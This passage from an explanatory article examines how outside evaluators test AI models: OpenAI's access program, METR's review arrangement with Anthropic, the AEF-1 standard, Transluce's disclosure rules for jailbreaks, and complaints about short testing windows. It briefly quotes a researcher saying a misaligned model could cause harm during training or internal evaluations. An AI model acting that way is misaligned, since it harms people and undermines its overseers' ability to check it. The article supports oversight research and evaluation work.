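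The access is much deeper than anything the 2024 campaign requested. Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. This is a change for the industry, since IBM was the only one of 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index that gave outside entities such as auditors access to its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

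It is less clear who pays for OpenAI's program and how much control the company has over publication. METR said in an earlier report that it takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Some of its staff and collaborators also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

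METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how publication can work. METR did the work under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell whether any edits corrected technical errors or softened criticism, but METR did disclose the arrangement.

An agreement of this kind presumably authorizes the tests it covers, so an invited evaluator needs no safe harbor for them. But an invited evaluator who used an ordinary account to test something outside the agreement would apparently face the same rules as everyone else.

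### The AEF-1 standard

Several evaluators have tried to make their working conditions visible through AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions of a test and their own conflicts of interest. They must also have a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

Transluce, whose head of governance chairs the forum, published such a policy in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently. Transluce usually tells the developer about a vulnerability first, then publishes within 60 days unless the two agree on a longer delay. A universal jailbreak generally counts as a vulnerability. For flaws such as manipulation, hate speech or harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer.

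The exception depends on whether the developer could fix the flaw soon and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot gives teenagers self-harm advice, for example, publishing at once might lead parents to choose a safer product while giving malicious users little they could exploit. The campaign's 2024 draft had no such exception.

Transluce may also withhold advance notice from developers that offer no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers or evaluators. This gives companies only a modest reason to offer a safe harbor, because Transluce is a single organization and a developer that wants its help can invite it in under contract. Transluce acknowledges that such contracts may include nondisclosure terms that prevent it from following its policy. In those cases, it promises only to respect the policy's spirit.

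### Complaints about time and access

AEF-1 has already shown how little time some evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the model's release, though under the standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expected the problem to get worse.

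Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that other testers say they now sometimes get days for testing where they used to get weeks. Many share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its cap, so they cannot run large tests before the release. Rate limits were among the restrictions the campaign had wanted developers to lift for good-faith researchers, and they also hamper testers the developers invited.

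Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought the tests were short and access was limited because companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, similarly told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. He proposes a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

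An evaluator who gets four days can overlook a flaw that four weeks would have revealed, whether the developer is hiding something or rushing to release a product. None of these testers accused a company of cutting a test short to hide something.

### The case for choosing evaluators

Developers have good reasons to choose who gets internal access. Source code and unreleased models are trade secrets, and a stolen model could be dangerous. Some failures also appear before release, when uninvited testers cannot see them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the attack on Hugging Face that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account could not have discovered that attack as it happened.

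Qualified people are also scarce. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has evaluated both nuclear and AI safety, thought anyone with the necessary expertise would probably have worked alongside people at the companies. A rule excluding everyone with such ties might leave almost nobody to do the work.

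These arguments support vetting people for access to internal systems, but they do not explain why the developer should do the vetting. The open letter of 2024 asked companies to let independent reviewers assess researchers' applications, because companies that choose their own evaluators can avoid difficult ones. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators in 2026, and an organization they passed over has no known way to appeal. An outside body could judge applicants' security and competence without knowing trade secrets, and the developer could keep a veto for real security risks.

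The arguments also have little bearing on released products. OpenAI can let METR examine a training run and still allow strangers to test ChatGPT. It distinguishes investigations that need sustained work on site from those that "primarily evaluate deployed or soon to be deployed models or review public documentation". For deployed models, the main reasons for restricting testers are that their prompts look like misuse and that some of their findings could help criminals. The campaign addressed the first concern with registration and appeals, but only partly addressed the second.

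Invited evaluators also leave many subjects to others. METR assessed whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and stated that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. OpenAI's four agreements concern alignment, monitoring and training. As ITPro describes them, none covers bias, copied film frames or self-harm advice to teenagers. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society could also act as evaluators. They may be the only evaluators for the subjects the agreements omit, and most of them would be working from ordinary accounts.
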